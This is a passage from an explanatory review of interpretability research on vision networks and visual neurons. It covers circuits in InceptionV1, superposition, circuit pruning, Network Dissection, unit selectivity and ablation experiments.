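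Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, did not use a model of the cell. They worked in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, a later area than V4, with the generator that Nguyen and colleagues had used for artificial units. Each experiment began with 40 random textures. After each round, the program kept the codes of the ten images that excited the cell most unchanged, and made 30 new codes by mixing and mutating the old ones. In 45 of 46 experiments, the response to the generated images changed significantly over the rounds, almost always upwards. In 25 experiments, the strongest responses to generated and natural images differed significantly, and the generated image produced the stronger response in all but one.

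As with artificial units, the generator could add details of its own. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026) describes a check in which one cell's responses guide two searches at the same time, each with a different generator.

### A two-part receptive field in mice

A single best image cannot show how an image can change and still excite the cell strongly. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) extended the method of Walker and colleagues to make 20 images for each cell, in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. The images had to differ as much as possible while each produced at least 85% of the best image's response in the model. The model covered 33,714 cells from 14 mice, and its predictions had a median correlation of 0.71 with the real responses, after correction for noise. When the researchers tested the images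 on 500 of these cells in eight mice, the average response was 75% of the response to the best image.

Many cells had a receptive field in two parts. One part preferred a fixed pattern, and the other responded to almost any crop from a particular texture. To test this, Ding and colleagues built images that combined a fixed pattern with a varying texture. These produced 86% of the response to the original 20 images, while images made entirely of varying texture produced only 31%. Both parts contributed to the response, which fell to 74% when the fixed pattern in the best image was blanked out and to 33% when the textured part was.

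The two parts also tended to prefer different frequencies. In a random sample of 1,200 cells from six mice, about 77% preferred finer detail in the textured part, and about 5% preferred the opposite. The researchers then used the model to search more than a million crops from bird photographs with marked outlines. In the crops that excited the model cells most, the division between the two parts matched the bird's outline better than in random crops. When they replaced the birds and backgrounds with striped patterns, 99.1% of the cells preferred a crop that contained a boundary. The preferred boundary was a change in frequency alone for 39.2% of cells, in angle alone for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%.

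Ding and colleagues point out the close parallel with high-low frequency detectors. Their search did not assume that cells would compare frequencies, so that assumption cannot explain the resemblance. But the match is only partial, because both sides of the detector in InceptionV1 draw on general texture groups, while in mice the coarse side usually prefers a fixed pattern. The tests with birds and stripes also took place only in the model, which is a convolutional network too, so they are weaker evidence than the recordings from live cells.

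### Shared images or a shared algorithm?

Different learning procedures can produce the same feature from similar images, as the first-layer Gabor filters show. Networks that share high-low frequency detectors usually have other things in common, including training on ImageNet, convolution and the task of labelling objects. Ponce and colleagues make a related point about brains, which are likely to prefer images with natural statistics because they also learn from real-world images.

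The mouse result narrows down which statistics could matter. Blurred backgrounds are common in photographs partly because of camera lenses, but mice do not learn to see from photographs. If their cells and the artificial units have a common cause, it is more likely to be a general property of scenes, such as the difference in texture between neighbouring surfaces.

To show that mice use the same algorithm, researchers would have to trace the cells that supply each part of the receptive field. Ding and colleagues took a step towards this with MICrONS, a dataset that combines recordings from a mouse's visual cortex with a map of its connections. They compared 706 connected pairs of V1 cells with pairs whose fibres ran close together without connecting. They scored how varied each cell's preferred images were, from 0 for an ideal simple cell to 1 for an ideal complex cell. The receiving cell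 scored higher than the sending cell by 0.16 in connected pairs and 0.14 in the others. The difference is small, but it fits Hubel and Wiesel's idea that more tolerant cells receive input from less tolerant ones. The comparison does not show whether separate groups of cells supply the fine and coarse parts of the receptive field, as they do in InceptionV1.

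## Dog heads and cars: circuits that combine parts

The weights into a later unit can show whether the unit responds to the arrangement of an object's parts or just adds the parts up. Olah and colleagues traced two circuits in the middle layers of InceptionV1, one for dog heads and one for cars. The dog-head circuit is their best evidence that the arrangement of parts matters, and the car circuit led them to an explanation of polysemantic units.

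### Two pathways for dog heads

ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, and many units in InceptionV1 respond to parts of dogs. The dog-head circuit spans four layers. In three of them, separate units respond to left-facing and right-facing heads, forming two mirrored pathways. At each step, the units in one pathway inhibit those in the other. The circuit ends in units that respond to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases".

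Some units in the pathways detect a head together with a neck. Their weights from earlier head detectors are positive only on the side where the head belongs. A simplified version has two positions, left and right. The left-facing unit receives +1 from a left-facing head on the left, +1 from a neck on the right, and −1 from a right-facing head in either position. It subtracts 1 before its ReLU, so one part alone does not activate it. The right-facing unit is its mirror image, and a final unit adds the two outputs. The last column of the table shows a "jumble" unit, which adds any head to any neck, wherever they are, and also subtracts 1.

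| Image | Left-facing unit | Right-facing unit | Final unit | Jumble unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-facing head on the left, neck on the right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right-facing head on the right, neck on the left | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Left-facing head on the right, neck on the left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both the final unit and the jumble unit respond to dogs facing either way, but the jumble unit also responds when the head is on the wrong end of the neck. To exclude that arrangement, the network has to detect left-facing and right-facing dogs separately before it combines the two cases.

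Because the pathways inhibit each other, the circuit also behaves somewhat like an exclusive OR, which is true if exactly one of two things is true. Let *l* and *r* be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head at one place. If each pathway subtracts the other's evidence, the final unit computes

$$\max(0,\,l-r)+\max(0,\,r-l)$$

This gives 1 when only one kind of head is present and 0 when the evidence for both is equal.

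Position matters in the real joining step too. The weights from left-facing and right-facing heads extend from the centre in different directions, so that the snouts meet at the same point. When the snout is at the centre, the rest of a left-facing head is to the right, and the rest of a right-facing head is to the left.

In their article on equivariance, Olah and colleagues describe another example: mirrored units that respond to a person beside an animal. Human detectors excite each unit on the person's side and inhibit it on the animal's side, while dog detectors do the reverse.

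Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that the network had learned this solution, since a jumble would have been easier. They also note that parts of heads influence the later head detectors through more direct connections that bypass the left and right pathways. The real units may therefore respond both to the arrangement of parts and to some of the cruder evidence that a jumble unit would use.

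There is less evidence for the dog-head units than for the curve detectors. In his 2020 talk, Olah considered whether unit 409 of mixed4b, which responds to photographs of dog heads, might detect only snouts or a kind of fur found only on heads. He rejected both explanations because the optimised picture contains a snout, eyes and fur in roughly the arrangement of a head. This is suggestive at best, because such pictures have done poorly in tests of what causes a unit to respond.

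The talk also reported a more direct test, in which removing the detector for a right-facing head and neck caused the network to misclassify animals that face right. This suggests that the network uses the unit and that the left-facing pathway cannot fully replace it, though the slides give no error rates. Olah and colleagues planned an article that would analyse the circuit in depth and test it by editing the weights, but none of the nine articles in Distill's Circuits thread is devoted to it.

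### The car detector

Unit 447 of mixed4c detects cars. Its strongest inputs from mixed4b are three units that detect wheels, windows and car bodies. The weights are positive for windows at the top of the filter and for wheels at the bottom, so the unit responds to the arrangement of a car's parts, much as the head-and-neck units respond to the arrangement of a dog's.

Olah and colleagues found that the car unit's output goes to a number of units in the next layer that seem mainly to detect dogs, although they had expected to find a similar car detector there. The network had already separated cars from everything else, so an inability to tell cars from dogs cannot explain why it later mixes them. They concluded that polysemantic units are "in some sense, deliberate", and suggested that mixing features in this way saves units for more important tasks.

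### Polysemantic units

The best-known polysemantic unit in InceptionV1 is number 55 in mixed4e, the cat-and-car unit from *Feature Visualization*. Olah and colleagues later described it as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. The optimised pictures contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a shape or texture that these might share.

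Units like this led *Feature Visualization* to question whether single units are the right elements to study. It also found that random directions in a layer's activations often seemed interpretable, though less often than single units did. Units therefore have some special status, but a feature need not correspond to a single unit.

Superposition is one possible explanation. A layer with *n* units has only *n* perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. If a network gives each feature one of these nearly perpendicular directions, it can store far more features than it has units. Each feature is then spread over several units, and each unit responds to several features. The features also interfere with one another, because activating one slightly activates others.

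### Three features in two units

A small example shows how a network can recover the features. Suppose that unit 1 mainly detects long-snouted dogs and unit 2 short-snouted dogs, and that a car activates both. With $u_1$ and $u_2$ as the two outputs, units in the next layer can compute

$$\text{long}=\max(0,u_1-u_2),\quad \text{short}=\max(0,u_2-u_1),\quad \text{car}=\max(0,u_1+u_2-1)$$

| Image | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | Long | Short | Car |
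|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-snouted dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Short-snouted dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both dogs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Car and long-snouted dog | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Faint car | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three rows are correct, so two units can represent three features if only one is present at a time. The fourth row is completely wrong because two dogs together produce the same outputs as a car. In the fifth, the dog is correct but the car appears twice as strong as it should. In the last row, the subtraction that prevents a single dog from looking like a car also hides a faint car. The features interfere only when they occur together at one position of the filter, so a car and a dog at opposite ends of a photograph may cause no trouble.

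Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce such codes. Their model compresses a list of features *x* into a shorter list *h* and then tries to rebuild it:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h+b)$$

Training adjusts *W* and *b* to reduce the error, and errors in important features count for more. Elhage and colleagues gave the model five features of varying importance and only two numbers in *h*. When all the features were usually present, the model stored the two most important ones at right angles and did not store the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

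Two features can share one dimension with little interference if both are rare. Suppose the model stores them in opposite directions, as $h=x_1-x_2$, and recovers them as max(0, *h*) and max(0, −*h*). If only one feature is present, the model recovers it exactly at any strength, because the ReLU sets the other output to 0. If both are present at full strength, *h* is 0 and both are lost. If each feature occurs independently with probability *p*, then among the cases with at least one feature, the share with both is *p*/(2 − *p*), which is one in three for *p* = 0.5, one in 19 for *p* = 0.1 and one in 199 for *p* = 0.01. Without the ReLU, even a single feature would cause interference, and Elhage and colleagues found that a purely linear model never stored more features than it had dimensions.

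*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) states more generally that far fewer features must be active at any one time than there are units, and that there must be far fewer units than features. Dogs, cars and most other objects are absent from most positions in most photographs, so the first condition plausibly holds for InceptionV1. But Elhage and colleagues chose their features and made them rare, and they say it is very unclear how much carries over to real networks.

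A unit can also become polysemantic by chance. According to the survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), Lecomte and colleagues proved that random starting weights can give some units several features even when there are more units than features. In the car circuit, a clean car detector in mixed4c shows that the network can separate cars from dogs, but the mixing in the next layer could either save space or be left over from the starting weights.

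### Twenty-five connections in one weight

Polysemantic units make circuits much harder to understand. If a unit with five meanings connects to another unit with five meanings, the 25 possible connections between meanings all share the same weights. The network cannot strengthen one without strengthening the others, so it has to correct the unwanted ones through other units.

In the two-unit code, for example, the car detector has a weight of +1 from unit 1, which mainly detects long-snouted dogs. Read alone, this weight suggests that long-snouted dogs are evidence for a car. The actual rule is clear only when the weight is read together with the weight from unit 2 and the constant −1. Curve circuits were easier to read because most units at both ends of a connection had one main meaning.

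### Extracting circuits automatically

Olah and colleagues chose their examples to be illustrative, and their diagrams leave out many small weights. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* examines what justifies keeping only three connections into the car unit, and how the wheel and window detectors are themselves built. Its method can trace a unit back to the pixels and measures how much of the unit's behaviour remains after pruning.

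The method scores each kernel, which is the grid of weights that connects one channel to another. For a kernel with output $a_{h,w}$ at each position, and a target unit with response *f*, the score is

$$S=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\left|a_{h,w}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{h,w}}\right|$$

where *H* and *W* are the height and width of the grid of outputs. A kernel scores highly only if it is active and the target is sensitive to it. An output of 2 with a gradient of 0.1 contributes 0.2, while an output of 0.5 with a gradient of 2 contributes 1. The method keeps the kernels with the highest scores, sets the rest to zero and does no retraining.

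The researchers tested 60 units in each of five networks, including InceptionV1, on 2,000 photographs. Pruning by gradient-based scores preserved the units' responses better than pruning by weight size. They then pruned circuits for all 896 units in the last three convolutional layers of AlexNet. In a version trained to have sparser weights, every unit's responses still correlated above 0.99 with the originals after the researchers removed half of the kernels. Results varied widely with heavier pruning. One unit in the third layer kept highly correlated responses with only 13 of its 12,864 kernels, and its diagram showed that it mainly responds to a magenta dot. But when the researchers kept only 0.1% of kernels, about 81% of the circuits in the sparser network had no path left from the image to the unit.

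Pruning can also test whether a polysemantic unit detects a hidden common feature. One unit in the sparser AlexNet responded to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. The researchers pruned one circuit to preserve the unit's response to terriers and another to preserve its response to metal. With enough pruning, each circuit kept its own response and lost much of the other. The two circuits shared most of their first-layer kernels but diverged in later layers. As a control, the researchers split the same images at random into two mixed groups, and the resulting circuits were almost identical. A unit for monkey faces and written text also separated into two circuits. These results are better evidence than the pictures of unit 55 that polysemantic units combine separate computations. *PURE* (2024) uses the same idea to divide a unit for dogs and mazes into two "virtual"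 units.

In *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) studied the car circuit itself, using a similar score for pairs of units in successive layers. From 100 photographs of cars, their method selected five units in each of three layers of InceptionV1. These included all four units in the original circuit, along with other car detectors. Some of those detectors were in mixed4d, so dog units are probably not the only units in that layer that carry information about cars.

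Rajaram and colleagues then retrained InceptionV1 on composite images, such as a tabby cat beside pyjamas, and cut connections within circuits for single objects. Cutting the circuits found by their method greatly reduced accuracy on images containing that object. Cutting circuits whose units were chosen by weight size had a negligible effect, as did cutting circuits chosen at random. This is evidence against using weight size as a general guide to finding circuits, though Olah and colleagues had started from a unit they already knew to be a car detector.

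*Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* (Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle, 2025), presented at the Vision Sciences Society's annual meeting, extended pruning to all 1,000 of AlexNet's output categories and measured how well each circuit could replace the full network. A median of 5.0% of connections was enough to reach 85% of the full network's score. Scores often rose as pruning began, to a median peak of 188% of the original with 13.3% of connections left. Pairs of circuits shared anything from under 1% to over 99% of their connections. Andrade and colleagues suspect that inhibition settles competition between pathways in the full network. If so, a sparse diagram leaves out important connections and describes a network that behaves differently from the original.

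Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certified Circuits* that swapping a few photographs for equivalent ones can also change a circuit unpredictably. They ran a pruning method on 1,000 random subsets of a class's photographs and kept only the channels that it selected reliably. For the class "digital watch", this removed channels that responded to hands and wrists. In a 101-layer ResNet, the average circuit labelled 95% of its class's photographs correctly with about a third of the channels. Ordinary pruning reached 83% with 70% of the channels, and the full network reached 78%.

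These accuracies are hard to interpret because the test used only photographs of the circuit's own class. A circuit that labelled every image "digital watch" would score 100%. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, the full network scored 7% and the stable circuits scored 94%. This could mean that pruning removed misleading features, or that it left a network biased towards one answer.

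## Object detectors in scene networks and the effect of removing them

InceptionV1 learned from labels that include dog breeds and kinds of car, so its units for dogs and cars are not very surprising. Networks trained only to name scenes provide a cleaner test because they are given no labels for objects such as beds and lamps, yet they still develop units that respond to them. Researchers disagree about whether these units should be called detectors and how much the networks depend on them.

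### Objects without object labels

*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) compared two networks with AlexNet's design. One was trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the other on 205 types of scene, using 2.4 million photographs from Places. The researchers expected the scene network to rely on objects, since a room is a bedroom mostly because it has a bed, wherever the bed stands.

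"Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs" tested whether a scene network uses objects by simplifying photographs that the network labelled correctly. People had already outlined every object in these photographs. A program removed one object at a time, always the one whose removal lowered the correct scene's score the least, until the network gave a wrong label. The bed was among the last things left in 87% of bedrooms, compared with 28% for the wall and 21% for the window. Bookcases remained in 96% of bookstores and paintings in 81% of art galleries. The network as a whole therefore uses objects, but this test does not show which units respond to them.

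Zhou and colleagues first measured which part of an image affected each unit's response. They took the photographs that activated the unit most and covered an 11×11-pixel patch at about 5,000 positions in each, mapping how much the response changed. They then centred the maps on the unit's most active position and averaged them. Units in the last convolutional layer depended on an area about 72 pixels wide, although their theoretical receptive field is 195 pixels wide. In the first layer the two widths were almost the same, at 18 and 19 pixels.

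Online workers then looked at the 60 image regions that activated each unit most. They named what the regions had in common, marked any that did not fit, and assigned the name to one of six categories, from simple elements and colours to whole scenes. Each set also included three images that the unit did not respond to, to check that the workers were paying attention. A unit's precision is the share of regions that fitted the name. About 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%, and the counts by category include only these.

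In both networks, units for simple elements and colours were most common in the early layers, and units for objects and scenes in the later ones. The ImageNet network had more units for object parts, peaking around the fourth convolutional layer, while the scene network had more for whole objects. Of the 256 units in the scene network's last convolutional layer, 15 detected buildings, 9 detected people and 6 detected lamps, each lamp unit responding most strongly to a particular type of lamp. The same layer of the ImageNet network had 15 units for dogs. In the scene network, 115 units did not detect objects, so the network may also rely on textures or parts.

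Training on scenes seems to favour detectors for objects that help to tell scenes apart, even though the training labels don't include objects. Zhou and colleagues used 8,220 fully outlined photographs to check whether the network had simply learned the most common objects. The number of units for an object had a correlation of 0.54 with how often the object appeared, and 0.84 with the number of scene types for which it was the most informative clue.

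### Network Dissection

Sixty regions are a small sample from the top of a unit's range, and collecting human labels is slow. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the labelling by treating every unit as an attempt to outline some concept. They combined several collections of photographs in which people had marked objects, parts and materials pixel by pixel, and textures and scenes for whole images. A program added a colour name for every pixel. This gave them 1,197 concepts. The algorithm works as follows:

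1. Run every photograph through the network and record the unit's response at each position.
2. Find the threshold that the response exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole dataset.
3. Enlarge each grid of responses to the size of the photograph and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked pixels with the pixels that carry each concept's label.
5. Give the unit the name of the best-matching concept, as long as its score is above 0.04.

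The score is called intersection over union, or IoU. For unit *k* and concept *c*,

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x|M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x|M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

where $M_k(x)$ is the set of pixels in photograph *x* where the unit is active, $L_c(x)$ is the set that carries the concept's label, and the bars count pixels. Suppose that a unit is active at 40 pixels, lamps cover 60, and 20 pixels belong to both sets. The two sets together cover 40 + 60 − 20 = 80 pixels, so the IoU is 20/80 = 0.25.

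A score of 0.04 is much easier to reach. In the same example, four shared pixels would be enough, since 4/96 is about 0.042, even though 36 of the 40 active pixels would lie outside the lamps. Bau and colleagues report that a different cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

The IoU also depends on how much of the image a concept covers. If a unit is active at 0.5% of pixels and the sky covers 10%, the IoU cannot exceed 0.05, even if every active pixel is sky. A low score can therefore mean that the unit matches the concept poorly or that the concept covers a much larger area than the unit's active pixels.

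Bau and colleagues applied the method to all five convolutional layers of AlexNet. Colours and textures dominated the first two layers, while detectors for objects and parts were most common in the fifth. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues later applied the method to a 16-layer VGG trained on Places365. They raised the share of active positions from 0.5% to 1% and used another network to outline the concepts. The table gives the number of different concepts that units matched in two of the last three convolutional layers.

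| Layer | Objects | Parts | Materials | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5_1 | 28 | 25 | 9 | 8 |
| conv5_3 (last) | 51 | 22 | 12 | 8 |

The number of object concepts nearly doubles over two layers, while the number of parts peaks at conv5_1 and then falls slightly. One would expect this if the network assembled objects from parts, but the counts, like Zeiler and Fergus's pictures, do not show which earlier units feed the later ones.

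The training task also affects which concepts appear. In the 2017 comparison, networks trained on scenes had detectors for more concepts than networks trained on ImageNet. Networks trained without human labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, had many detectors for textures but few for objects. One trained to colour greyscale photographs had almost no colour detectors, since its input contained no colour.

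### Single units and random directions

Finding interpretable units does not show that units are more meaningful than other directions in a layer's activations. If most directions matched some concept, any set of axes would produce a similar list of detectors. An earlier experiment by Szegedy and others had suggested this, because random combinations of units looked as meaningful as single units.

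Bau and colleagues tested the idea on the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places. They treated the 256 responses at each position as a list of numbers, *f*(*x*), and multiplied it by a random rotation matrix *Q*. This produced 256 new directions, each a mixture of all the units. The rotation loses no information, because the rest of the network, *g*, can undo it:

$$g\big(Q^{T}Qf(x)\big)=g\big(f(x)\big)$$

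The rotated network therefore gives the same labels as the original, but it had 80% fewer distinct detectors. Smaller rotations led to smaller losses.

Suppose unit $u_1$ responds to lamps and unit $u_2$ responds to beds. A 45° rotation replaces them with $(u_1+u_2)/\sqrt{2}$, which responds to both lamps and beds, and $(u_2-u_1)/\sqrt{2}$, which responds to beds but less when a lamp is nearby. Neither new direction matches a single object as well as the original units did.

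The result justifies studying single units, and it agrees with the experience reported in *Feature Visualization*. But random directions are a weak baseline, and a deliberate search could find directions that are more interpretable than the units. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) therefore defines a unit broadly to include any direction in a layer and the features of a sparse autoencoder.

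Training also affects how closely features align with individual units. Adding batch normalisation to AlexNet slightly improved its accuracy but substantially reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that normalisation makes it easier for training to rotate a layer's axes, similar to the rotation they had applied deliberately.

### Can the labels be trusted?

Network Dissection can only assign labels from its list of concepts, which is probably why it matched the whisker unit in InceptionV1 with cats. Similarly, people described one unit in the fourth layer of AlexNet as a window detector, while the algorithm labelled it as a chequered texture. Bau and colleagues accept that the quality of the method's results depends on its dataset. They asked online raters whether each label described most of the image patches that activated a unit, but only for units where raters had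 already agreed with a description written by a person.

| Convolutional layer | Units with an agreed description | Raters accept the human label | Raters accept the automatic label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

Network Dissection's automatic labels are best in the last layer, where the dataset has many names for what the units detect, and worst in the first, because the dataset has few names for simple patterns. Even in the last layer, raters rejected more than a quarter of the labels. A label is therefore a reasonable first guess only for units in late layers.

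A stronger check is to test the label on new photographs. Bau, Zhu and colleagues did this with unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of their scene network, which Network Dissection had labelled as an aeroplane detector with an IoU of only 0.09. The scene labels do not include aeroplanes, though the training scenes include airfields, hangars and runways. On ImageNet, a threshold on the unit's strongest response separated the two aeroplane classes from all the others with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy here is the average of the share of aeroplane photographs that exceed the threshold and the share of other photographs that stay below it. A unit with a low IoU can therefore still distinguish its object fairly well.

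Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, tested labels on new images on a much larger scale. They described patches of agricultural photographs with numerical measures of properties such as edges and texture, and had a program derive rules for what activates each neuron. Of 48,013 neuron-property pairs, 27.4% held up on images the program had not used. The average was 40.2% in the networks' middle layers and 12.0% in the deep ones.

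This seems to contradict the finding that automatic labels improve with depth. The results probably differ because they use different vocabularies to describe units. Measures of edges and texture suit the middle layers, and object names suit the last ones, so neither result shows that one depth is more interpretable in general.

### Are the units good detectors?

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) argue that researchers have been too quick to call units object detectors. They recorded the responses of more than 5,000 units in the last three hidden layers of AlexNet to about 720,000 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly. They then compared several measures of selectivity. The table gives three scores for unit 1199 in the sixth layer, which responds to monarch butterflies.

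| Measure | What it compares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | The share of the 60 strongest photographs that show monarchs | 0.98 |
| Selectivity index | The average response to monarchs and the average response to everything else | 0.92 |
| Maximum informedness | The share of monarchs above a threshold minus the share of other photographs above it, at the best threshold | 0.82 |

The precision score means that 59 of the 60 photographs that activated the unit most strongly showed monarchs. The dataset contained 1,241 monarchs, however, and the other 1,182 activated the unit less strongly, including 72 that did not activate it at all. As with the curve unit, a very strong response is good evidence of the feature, but many examples of the feature produce only a weak response.

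A lower threshold includes more photographs of monarchs but also more of other things. At the threshold with the best informedness, more than 99% of the photographs that activated the unit did not show monarchs, mostly because monarchs are rare. A unit that responded to 90% of 1,000 monarch photographs and 10% of 700,000 others would have an informedness of 0.8, but it would produce 900 correct responses and 70,000 false alarms.

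The same applies to the aeroplane unit, because aeroplanes make up only two of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. If the unit makes both kinds of error at the same rate, only about one in 85 photographs above its threshold shows an aeroplane. Balanced accuracy and the false-alarm share both describe the unit correctly, but only the false-alarm share depends on how rare aeroplanes are.

The selectivity index can mislead because it relies on averages. It gives a perfect score of 1 to a unit that responds to one photograph of a butterfly and to nothing else, but a score close to 0 to a unit that responds strongly to everything and always slightly more to butterflies. One unit in the seventh layer scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, although the most common class among the photographs that activated it most strongly was orangutans.

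Gale and colleagues also tested bus detectors that *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), the journal version of the method, had identified in other networks. They used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of them from the three bus classes. The best unit was in InceptionV1 trained on ImageNet, and 58 of the 100 photographs that activated it most strongly were of buses. The unit in the same layer with the highest IoU for buses had no buses among its top 100.

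Of the unit's 100 strongest responses, 58 are to buses, whereas a random set of 100 photographs would contain 0.3 buses on average. The unit is therefore very strongly associated with buses, but the other 42 responses are errors. The test may be a little harsh, because each ImageNet photograph has only one label and a street scene containing a bus could be labelled as something else, whereas Network Dissection checks the pixels themselves. The single labels are unlikely to explain a unit with no buses at all.

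Gale and colleagues accept that what counts as an object detector is partly a question of terminology. One of the more lenient standards they suggest requires a unit, at some threshold, to respond to most examples of an object and to produce more correct responses than false alarms. They conclude that the units in these networks are not object detectors, and say they respond instead to unknown features that are somewhat more common in one class than in others. A network can still label images well with such units because its later layers combine evidence from many of them.

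### Removing units

Selectivity measures describe what activates a unit, not what the network does with the response. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, investigated whether the most selective units are also the most important. For each unit, they calculated

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

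where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average response to its favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average response to all the others. A unit that averages 6 for one class and 2 for the rest scores 4/8 = 0.5. They then set the unit's output to zero for every image and measured how much the network's error increased.

Morcos and colleagues compared units' selectivity with their importance, measured by the harm done by removing them, in a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. In the digit network, the correlation between selectivity and importance was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units did less harm on average. Most of this effect came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues warned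 that studying highly selective units, or making optimised pictures of them, may be misleading.

Their index measures selectivity for classes, not for objects or other features. In a network that labels ten types of room, a perfect lamp detector might have an average activation of 4 in five of them and 0 in the rest. The index compares one of those five with the average over the other nine classes, which is 16/9, or about 1.8, so the detector scores only 0.38. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure feature selectivity and that their results might not extend to it.

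Overall accuracy can also hide damage to a few classes, as Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) showed in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They removed a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on Places365. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. With 365 classes, a 23-point loss in one class lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class.

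Zhou, Sun and colleagues also confirmed the earlier result that removing a more selective unit affected overall accuracy less. But it affected the worst-hit class more, so both groups were right about the quantity they measured.

Looking only at the worst-affected class is risky because one of 365 classes may lose a good deal of accuracy by chance. Zhou, Sun and colleagues controlled for this by rotating the layer at random, as in the Network Dissection experiment, and removing random directions instead of units. The worst-affected class then lost less accuracy, so chance cannot explain the whole effect. Removing several units also did far more damage when the researchers chose the units for their effect on one class. Removing five such units reduced that class's accuracy by about 28 points and removing ten reduced it by more than 40, while removing random sets had almost no effect.

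*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes some units that matter to most classes, others that matter to particular classes, and some that do not seem to matter at all.

### Twenty units for a ski resort

Bau, Zhu and colleagues extended the ablation test to groups of units in their VGG scene network. For each type of scene, they ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced accuracy for that scene. They ranked the units on training photographs and tested the effect of removing them on other photographs, so chance effects in the test images could not influence the ranking.

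The four most important units for ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them reduced the network's accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0% at distinguishing ski resorts from other scenes. The table shows the effect of removing larger groups. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy in the middle column and 0.27% in the last.

| Units removed | Ski resort or not | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
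| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern for ski resorts also held on average across all 365 scenes. Removing a scene's 20 most important units reduced accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points.

This is strong evidence that the trained network relies on a small group of units for each scene, but weaker evidence about what those units contribute. Bau, Zhu and colleagues selected the units for the damage their removal caused, and the labels "snow" and "mountain" came from Network Dissection and share its limits. If the snow unit also responds to white walls or clouds, removing it would have the same effect on the network's recognition of ski resorts. More generally, though, units that mattered to many scenes matched their labelled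 concepts better than units that mattered to one or none.

The same paper also reports tests on a generator trained on photographs of churches, where the effect of changing units is visible in the pictures it produces. Some of its units match objects in those pictures. Removing the 20 units that best matched trees reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3% over 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed as they were, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. Switching on 20 door units added doors to buildings but almost never to trees or the sky. These units clearly influence the objects they match. Almost half of the tree area remained, however, so other units must help to draw trees.

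### Training selectivity up or down

Ablation shows what happens when a trained network loses a unit that the other units have learned to rely on, but not whether the network had to develop selective units at all. Duplicates can also hide a unit's importance. If two units detect beds, removing either one may do little harm even though removing both would harm the network. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) mentions an experiment that removed many units together and suggested that selectivity is mildly useful, contrary to the results for single units.

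Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided both problems by changing selectivity during training. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\text{loss}=\text{classification error}-\alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

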